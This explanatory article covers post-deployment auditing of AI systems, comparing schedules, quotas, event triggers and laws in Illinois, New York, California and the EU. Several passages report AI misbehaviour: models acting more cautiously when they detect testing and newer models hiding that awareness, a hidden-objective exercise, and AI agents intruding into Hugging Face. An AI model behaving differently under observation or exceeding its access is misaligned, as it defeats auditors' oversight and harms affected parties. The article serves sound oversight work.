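# Auditing AI systems after deployment: selection, triggers, random sampling and unlisted capabilities

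## Why AI systems are audited after release

In a post-deployment audit, someone other than the developer's product team runs a structured test or examination of an AI system that people are already using. The examiner may be a regulator, a firm hired by the developer, a government institute or a university researcher. Developers and outside testers also examine many systems before release. The main reason to examine them again afterwards is that developers soon change or replace the version that was tested.

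Suppose that in January an outside team asks a chatbot several hundred questions about making weapons, and it declines all of them. In March the company loosens the filter that blocks risky questions, because students complained that it was stopping their chemistry homework. In April an engineer rewrites the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. In June the company replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The chatbot's name, logo and web address stay the same. A customer who reads in June that the chatbot passed its safety test is reading about a combination of filter, prompt and model that is no longer available. The June version may be just as safe, but that can't be known without testing it.

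### Models, systems and audits

The model is the trained neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns an input into an output. Users interact with the deployed system, which is the model together with its system prompt, filters, tools, settings and routing (the rules that decide which of several models answers a request). A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a model name that stays the same even when the provider points it at a different snapshot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system after examining only one part. An auditor makes this error by testing a snapshot alone and then vouching for the whole product.

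The same authors, who propose a system of outside audits for the leading AI developers, use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Asking a chatbot several hundred questions about weapons and counting the refusals is an evaluation, whoever does it. An audit usually includes evaluations, but in an audit a qualified party examines technology, records and claims to assure other people that the claims are accurate or that the system meets a standard.

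Sources disagree about how independent an auditor must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts internal reviews as audits. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) prefers to call a product team's check of its own product an "evaluation" or an "assurance" exercise, and he argues that the value of any internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. Brundage and colleagues are stricter and argue that even a separate in-house audit department cannot give outsiders credible assurance on its own. Excluding only the product team is the least strict rule that still prevents people from auditing their own work.

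Monitoring is the broadest of these terms. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applies it to any measurement, possibly continuous, once a system is at least partly in operation. A dashboard that counts the chatbot's refusals each day would qualify. It might show that refusals fell by a third in March, but somebody would have to read the answers and test the chatbot to find out whether the extra answers were homework help or weapons advice.

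Practitioners have not settled the boundary between monitoring and auditing. CAISI held three workshops in 2025, and the resulting list of open problems includes one participant's question, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) would remove most of the difference, since it treats auditing as the continuous statistical monitoring of whether a system breaks set constraints. The narrower sense, in which an audit has a start, an end and a conclusion that somebody is accountable for, is more useful for anyone who has to plan and pay for audits.

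### What a test before release leaves out

Testers work in a controlled environment with prompts they wrote themselves, while users bring their own documents, tools and purposes, and some try to break the system. As Rao and colleagues point out, the same input can also produce different outputs on different runs. A harmful answer that appears once in many thousand attempts can therefore easily escape a test and still reach users of a popular product every day. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". Standard tests do worst on new kinds of use, because their designers could not write questions for tasks that nobody had yet thought of.

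Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. According to the same assessment, this became more common during 2025, and dangerous capabilities could go undetected in pre-release testing as a result. Vadlamani and colleagues cite an older case of a gamed test, the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which cars ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported a related effect in leading models. They kept the tasks the same and varied who the model appeared to be talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that models tended to answer supposed AI-lab employees more cautiously, after longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average, which is a reason not to discard all test results.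 But older models sometimes revealed this by remarking on the person's identity in their written reasoning, and newer models no longer do. Auditors of a live system face the same difficulty if their questions look like test questions.

AI systems can also change after release, as the chatbot did. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as providers adjust the model and the software around it and as users change their habits. Some of these adjustments are silent updates, which the provider never discloses.

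Even a system that stays the same can turn out to do more than its testers found. Testers have limited time before launch for elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing power and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to bring out what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from techniques applied after the main training run and from extra computing power at the time of use. This suggests that a user with better tools or more computing power could get a released model to do something its testers did not. If that ability is dangerous or prohibited and no rule or test suite names it in advance, it is an unlisted capability, and a test that works through a list will miss it both before and after release.

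AI systems still need to be tested before release. By the time an auditor finds a fault in a live system, the fault may already have harmed people, and Diakopoulos considers pre-release audits particularly necessary for certain high-risk or rare scenarios. Faults are also harder to repair after release. Providers have to correct a live system quickly, which Vadlamani and colleagues think rules out retraining the full model. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them.

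Two of the experts Krywko interviewed disagree about how much auditors can learn from live use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour in conditions that it does not identify as a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a random sample of real interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. This is a good objection to relying on samples alone, but it is weaker against an auditor who also gives the live system new and difficult tasks.

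### Who audits, and with what access

Public authorities audit to enforce rules, and they can demand documents and logs where the law allows. Government institutes have technical staff but usually no power to punish. The best known are CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

Contracted auditors negotiate their fee and terms privately with the developer, and the public does not always learn who they were. The fee is the obvious weakness, since an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Other professions commonly treat a single client who supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees as a threat to its independence. Brundage and colleagues suspect that specialist AI auditors would struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few leading developers.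 Critics were already calling the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system "audit-washing" when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected public comments on the subject, and the term appears in NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024).

Independent researchers, journalists and civil-society groups have no client to please and choose their own questions. They generally have no more access to the system than a paying customer does. Ordinary users also report failures that no tester looked for.

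| Kind of access | What the auditor can do | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Send inputs to the system and read the outputs | Outside researchers, civil-society groups, users |
| Queries with extras ("grey-box") | Also see internal scores, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or query a version with the filters switched off | Contracted auditors, government institutes, some regulators |
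| Weights and logs ("white-box") | Also inspect or modify the model itself and read training records and logs of real use | The developer's own teams, some regulators |

The middle row matters because an auditor limited to queries cannot tell why a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. The model may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may be holding it back. A version with few safeguards lets the auditor distinguish between the two and helps show what could happen if the safeguards failed. The auditor still needs the ordinary version, because the public uses that one. With access to the weights, the auditor can also check whether someone could remove the model's trained-in refusals by fine-tuning it, an example Diakopoulos gives. The rows are a simplification, and Brundage and colleagues would count a sample of internal logs as grey-box access.

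There is some direct evidence that access changes what auditors find. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. One exercise cannot show how large the effect is in general. More material is also not always better. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

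Deep access tends to bring auditors closer to the company. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo objected to the company's right to redact sensitive passages, although Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Researchers who work from outside avoid both problems but give up most of the access.

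### Four decisions

Every audit programme has to settle which systems to test, when, what to test for, and how long the result counts.

An auditor chooses what to examine from a list called the sampling frame. For a regulator, this might be a register of all chatbots on sale in a country. For an auditor of one chatbot, it might be the log of last month's conversations. Products missing from the register and conversations the provider did not log have no chance of being selected. Cost also limits how much of the list an auditor can cover. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that auditing a leading developer costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the confidence an audit supports. At that price, a hypothetical programme with $10 million a year could pay for about 16 to 33 audits.

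An authority can time audits by the calendar or by events. It may commit to a quota, which is a number of audits fixed in advance for a period. It may also set triggers, which are events or measurements that start an audit under a rule made beforehand. A serious incident, such as the intrusion of OpenAI's agents into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, is an obvious candidate. Brundage and colleagues propose checking more often what changes faster, with a deep look at a company's governance once or twice a year, a review after each major release or incident, and continuous automated checks on the system's behaviour. This is sensible but has no track record in AI, and participants in CAISI's workshops were still asking how often to audit.

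Deciding what an audit should test for is partly a choice of values. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that its false alarm rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues show that an auditing tool can confirm both claims, because each side used a different definition of fairness. Definitions of AI safety are even looser. NTIA said that an audit should at least be able to check a developer's claims about its system's performance, its limits and the controls around it.

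A test's sensitivity is the chance that it flags a system or an output that has the property the auditor is looking for. It depends on the testers as well as the test. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and search for weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red-teaming results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

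Detection probability is the chance that the whole programme finds a violation that exists, and it depends on both selection and sensitivity. Suppose a regulator draws one chatbot in five each year, and its test catches half of the violations in the chatbots it draws. A given violation then has about one chance in ten of being found that year. A better test would not find violations in the four out of five chatbots that were not drawn, and auditing more chatbots would achieve little if the test cannot detect the problem.

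The last decision is how long to rely on the finding. An auditor can give it a validity period or tie it to stated conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the system. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once a condition no longer holds. It is hard to say which changes are material, meaning large enough that people can no longer rely on the earlier result. Auditors can presumably ignore a corrected typing error in the system prompt but not a new model. For most changes in between, such as the chatbot's looser filter in March, they have no agreed threshold like the one accountants use for errors in a company's books.

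## Audits on a fixed schedule or quota

The simplest way to schedule audits is to fix their timing or number in advance. An authority can require an audit of every covered system or company at a set interval, such as once a year. Or it can set a quota, such as 12 inspections a year, and decide later which systems or companies to inspect.

Suppose a register lists 60 chatbots. Auditing each one yearly means paying for 60 audits a year, or 120 if the register doubles. A quota of 12 audits a year costs about the same however many chatbots are registered, but the average time between audits of each chatbot rises from five years to ten if the register doubles. Illinois and New York City have both chosen a yearly interval for AI. The best-known quotas come from arms control.

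### The Illinois audit law

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California and New York already had similar laws on safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires an independent audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Operations used for later fine-tuning count towards the 10^26 threshold. The duty applies to the company, so a developer with five such models still needs only one audit a year.

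Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Lawmakers originally planned for 2027, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. In the same report, legislator Daniel Didech was confident that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the work. Nobody has yet performed an audit under the Act, so his claim is untested.

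The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

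Section 10 also requires a yearly review of the framework and a public transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The auditor must check all these requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out the framework.

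In Illinois's AI safety law, the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15 and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20, so the required audit covers neither. An auditor would still look at the framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act in general. Illinois will accept a federal standard as a substitute for its own rules only if that standard includes audits of incident reporting, even though its own law doesn't require them.

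The Act does not require the auditor to test what a model can do. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons and to withhold any model that scores above 60. A model scores 55 and goes on sale. The auditor can confirm that the test took place, that the right people saw the score and that they followed the rule, but does not have to ask the model about pathogens or decide whether 60 is a sensible limit. Because developers set their own thresholds, a company that faithfully follows a lax framework could come out of the audit better than one that sometimes breaks a strict framework.

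An auditor may choose to do more. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which might one day include testing the model. The access rule covers "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, but it does not mention access to the model. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

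Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. The report must list the people involved, explain the method, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, or require a developer to change auditors after some years.

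Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. This is a serious weakness, because only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, and the developer decides which passages the Attorney General reads. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, both less than 1 per cent of any covered company's yearly revenue.

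### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, has a longer record. It forbids employers and employment agencies in the city to use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses such a tool.

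For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two that the tool advanced. A group's "impact ratio" is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score candidates, auditors use the share of each group that scored above the median.

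US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool produced a ratio of 0.5 could publish the figure and comply with the law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched as job seekers would to see whether 391 employers had published an audit, five months after the law took effect. Eighteen employers (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit report, and 13 (about 3 per cent) had posted the notice to candidates.

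The 373 employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could buy identical software and give its scores different weight, so that only one of them needs an audit. An employer without a published report might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, might have put the report where the students could not find it, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law.

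Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results, because a bad impact ratio could help somebody bring a discrimination case, which might cost much more than the fine for having no audit. Wright and colleagues put that fine at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Enforcement depended on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

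Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies appeared in them. The city had no public collection of reports, and the search took hundreds of hours. The researchers also found that employers and auditors were replacing each yearly audit with the new one at the same web address, so checking whether a tool had become fairer since the previous year required a saved copy of the old audit.

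The reports were also hard to compare. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that most of the reassuring ratios are less certain than they look. Depending on how these applicants fared, the ratios could often fall below four-fifths.

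New York's main mistake was to set a deadline without a list of who had to meet it. Illinois has partly avoided this. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. Once audits begin, anyone can compare the list with the published audit reports. A developer could still fail to file, but Illinois defines large frontier developers by computing power and revenue, which leave less room for interpretation than New York's phrase "substantially assist".

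### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on who may audit AI, but neither requires companies to undergo an audit. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, the criteria and application process for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says that developers need not hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers may still have some reason to hire one, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider an audit done to a recognised standard, although the audit does not decide the case.

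AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without joining a public register. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client during the audit, and people can report auditors' misconduct to the state. If California later adopts a yearly audit rule like that of Illinois, it will already have a list of auditors. A few other proposals would go further, including a discussion draft in Congress that, according to DLA Piper, would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed auditors.

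### Inspection quotas in arms control

New START, the last treaty to limit the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Up to ten could take place at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and up to eight at other sites, such as storage and repair facilities. The inspecting side chose the site and gave short notice. Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

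The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at the large class of industrial plants that pose a lower risk. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the number of such plant sites the country has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections. The maximum applies from 340 sites upwards, so inspectors can visit no more than 2 per cent of the sites in a country that has 1,000. Challenge inspections, which a member state can request when it suspects a breach, do not count towards the limit.

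Both treaties set a maximum number of inspections. Governments agreed to it partly to limit how often foreigners could enter their military bases and factories, and inspectors were free to make fewer visits. An AI regulator that wants companies to take audits seriously also needs a minimum. Otherwise, a budget cut could reduce the number of audits to zero without anybody breaking a rule.

Researchers working on how to verify an international agreement on AI have borrowed the on-site visit from arms control, with data centres in place of missile bases. Visits suit data centres fairly well, since large ones are hard to hide and inspectors can count chips, but a small yearly quota works less well. Moving a missile takes time and may be visible to satellites, so a count made in March is still useful evidence in April. But the operator of a data centre can start a forbidden training run an hour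 after the inspectors leave, without moving any chips. A quota of 18 visits would also require a way to monitor the chips between visits, such as tamper-resistant records of their activity.

### Strengths and weaknesses

A fixed schedule treats companies equally. The regulator does not have to justify choosing one developer over another, and an audit implies no suspicion. The schedule also protects the regulator, who might otherwise hesitate to audit a company with powerful friends.

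The cost is also easier to predict. A developer that knows it needs one audit a year can agree a price beforehand, and an auditor can hire staff for work it knows is coming. Investigations after an incident are harder to budget for. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to a model) to investigate the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI provided the credits free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator McNerney's website. The $400,000 is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest assurance level. An investigator who cannot predict such a cost may have to accept help from the company under investigation.

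Regular audits should also let people compare results across companies and years, but only if auditors measure the same things and somebody keeps the old reports. New York did not ensure either. Illinois requires auditors to explain their method but doesn't prescribe one, so two developers' reports in 2028 may be no easier to compare than New York's.

The most common objection to fixed schedules is that companies prepare for a date they know. Some preparation serves part of the law's purpose, as when a developer rushes to complete an overdue risk review in the month before the audit. The problem is changes that are easy to reverse. A chatbot's owner could tighten its filters in October, pass a test in November and loosen them in December. Documents are harder to adjust like this because an auditor can ask for dated records from the whole year. A known date is therefore a smaller problem for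 an audit of paperwork, as in Illinois, than for a test of how a system behaves.

Auditing at a uniform interval also takes as much effort for a harmless system as for a dangerous one. The Illinois thresholds limit this waste by covering only the largest developers. New York's rule applies the same yearly deadline to every tool it covers, however many people the tool screens. Internal auditors in large companies usually vary the interval. Their professional standards call for an audit plan based on a risk assessment, and for the assessment to be renewed at least once a year. A company might then audit its payments department every year and its staff canteen every four years. An AI regulator could also audit riskier chatbots more often, but it would be treating chatbots less equally and would have to defend its judgement of which ones are risky.

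The long gap between audits is the hardest weakness to fix because developers change their systems so often. The Illinois Act partly fills the gap by requiring developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. But developers write these reports themselves and decide in their own frameworks which modifications are substantial enough to require one. An independent auditor might not review that decision until months later.

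Surprise audits partly solve the problem of developers preparing for a known date. A regulator can commit to one audit per developer per year, draw the day at random and announce it that morning. Suppose a developer keeps its safeguards weak for six months of the year. It can always restore them before an audit whose date it knows, but an auditor who comes on a random day has about an even chance of finding them weak. The number of audits and most of the cost stay the same.

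A developer that knows it will be audited exactly once a year can relax until January if the auditor comes in February. The regulator can avoid this by setting the quota for the whole list of developers and allowing repeat visits, so that a company audited in February might be audited again in March. An auditor can test a public chatbot unannounced through an ordinary account, but needs an appointment to read confidential files on the company's premises. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor and will know roughly when the work begins, but the Act would still allow a contract that lets the auditor pick the day for any tests of the live system.

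## Audits set off by an event

An audit set off by an event can start before the next scheduled date. It also directs money towards systems that somebody has reason to suspect.

A true trigger requires an audit whenever a specified event occurs. Most existing laws are looser. Some only allow officials to order an audit after an event, and others only require someone to report the event.

### Events that can start an audit

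Apart from the provider's own updates, five kinds of event could lead an authority to audit a system.

| Event | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | A company's AI agents break into another company's computers | Harm that nobody traces back to the AI system |
| Complaint | A rejected job applicant suspects the hiring software | Harm that the victims cannot see |
| Whistleblower report | An engineer reveals that a colleague skipped a safety test | Problems that the staff do not know about or are afraid to report |
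| Expert alert | Outside scientists warn that a model could help attackers | Problems that the experts are not studying |
| Monitoring signal | A chatbot's refusals fall by a third in a week | Anything that the monitoring does not measure |

An incident often means harm has already happened. Whistleblowers and experts can give earlier warning, and an engineer who knows about a skipped test can tell the auditor exactly where to look. Monitoring can produce many signals within hours, but many will have innocent explanations. The chatbot's refusals might have fallen because a filter broke, or because school holidays began and students stopped asking it to write their essays.

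The developer controls much of the information that can set off an audit. It keeps the logs and is often the first to learn of an incident. If reporting an incident brings in auditors, the developer has a reason not to count borderline cases as incidents. Whistleblowers can partly make up for this.

### Incident reports in three US states

California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Illinois allows 72 hours, as does New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

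None of the three laws automatically requires a test of the model after an incident report. The state receives the developer's own account of what went wrong, and officials may ask questions, but no outside auditor has to examine the system. The yearly audit in Illinois may come many months after an incident. A shorter reporting deadline helps officials warn other people, but it does little to establish whether the developer has understood the cause or fixed it.

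### The European procedure

The European Union has gone further by giving a public authority the power to test a model itself. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers have extra duties if their models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers.

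The procedure can begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons. It allows the Commission to use its powers but doesn't require it to.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model on two grounds, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. First, the office may check whether a provider is meeting its obligations, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. Second, it may investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The second ground does not require the office to ask for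 documents first, and the words "in particular" mean that it need not wait for an alert. An incident or a newspaper report could be enough.

Before asking for access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. In its request for access, the office must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing.

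Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and can include the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It can match or exceed the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be, which prevents a provider from formally granting access but making it too slow to be useful.

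The Commission may also order the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. A provider that could read the test questions might adjust its filters to suit them, or work out which weakness the office suspected. Private auditors who query a model through an ordinary account do not have this protection.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, choosing them from the scientific panel, from a standing list drawn up after an open call, or through public procurement. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with this or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Few people are qualified to assess leading models, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so a strict ban might leave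 few candidates. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 allows it to require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion, several thousand times the maximum penalty in Illinois.

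Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

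So far the Commission has prepared the legal framework. It adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026, its enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the regulation came into force on 10 August. In May, Christoph wrote that the office could either ask all the companies that had signed the EU's code of practice to show how they were complying, or wait for a particular failure. Asking them all would give the office a baseline for judging later events, while waiting would make it depend on triggers.

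Staffing may determine whether the office can act on an alert from the scientific panel. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and he cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

### False alarms and missed violations

A trigger sorts systems into those that an auditor should examine and those that can wait. Like a medical screening test, it flags some systems that have nothing wrong with them and misses some that have problems.

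As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a regulator is responsible for 1,000 systems and 2 per cent of them, or 20, violate a rule. The trigger catches 80 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 16 violators and 49 of the 980 other systems, 65 in all. The share of flagged systems that are violators is

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 0.25.

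About three out of four triggered audits would examine a system that had broken no rule. But 65 audits of systems picked at random would find only one violator on average, even with a perfect test, so triggered audits would find about 12 times as many violators per audit. A politician who reads the yearly figures might still see the large share of audits that find no violation as a failure.

The regulator can choose how sensitive to make the trigger. If the trigger is a fall in a chatbot's refusals, for example, the regulator could order an audit after a fall of 10, 20 or 30 per cent. A lower threshold catches more violators but causes more false alarms. The next table continues the illustration, again with invented rates.

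| Threshold | Violators flagged (of 20) | Others flagged (of 980) | Audits needed | Violators among those audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Middle | 16 | 49 | 65 | 1 in 4 |
| Low | 19 | 196 | 215 | 1 in 11 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 45 audits and catches six more violators, while lowering it from middle to low adds 150 audits and catches only three more. If an audit cost $300,000, the lowest figure in the estimate by Brundage and colleagues, each of those last three violators would cost $15 million to find. That could be well worth paying to find a model that helps people make a pathogen, but far too much to find a missing notice on a website.

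When violations are rarer, a larger share of the flagged systems are false alarms. If only 2 systems in 1,000 were violators and the trigger worked as well as before, about one flagged system in 32 would be a violator. The most dangerous capabilities may well be the rarest, so a regulator looking for them should expect nearly all its alarms to be false. It can reduce the expense by making a cheap check before a full audit. The EU's information requests could serve as that check, since reading a provider's test records costs much less than testing its model.

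Nobody has reliable figures for how often AI audit triggers raise false alarms or miss violators. A regulator can learn its false alarm rate from the audits it carries out, but it can't learn how many violators it missed without checking some systems at random. Companies can also learn to avoid the trigger. A provider that knows a 20 per cent fall in refusals will trigger an audit might loosen its filter by 5 per cent a month.

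### What complaints missed in New York City

New York City's law on hiring software shows how weak a trigger can be in practice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general information line, with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

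A complaint can start an audit only if the applicant suspects that software played a part in the decision, knows that a law covers it, and complains to the right office. If, for example, one wronged applicant in ten telephoned and a quarter of those calls reached the right office, the department would hear from one wronged applicant in 40. Many applicants would not suspect that software was involved, because an employer that ignores the law will probably not tell them that it uses such a tool.

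The Comptroller also checked the quality of the department's reviews. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same 32 companies, some of them concerning the quality of the bias audits and the independence of the auditors. A single company could account for several of these potential violations, which are not court findings.

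The difference between 17 and 1 reflects the quality of the department's reviews, not its reliance on complaints. The 32 companies had all published an audit, and their names came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department already had those names and still overlooked most of the potential problems. The misrouted calls are better evidence about complaints, but neither finding shows how many employers were breaking the law without publishing anything.

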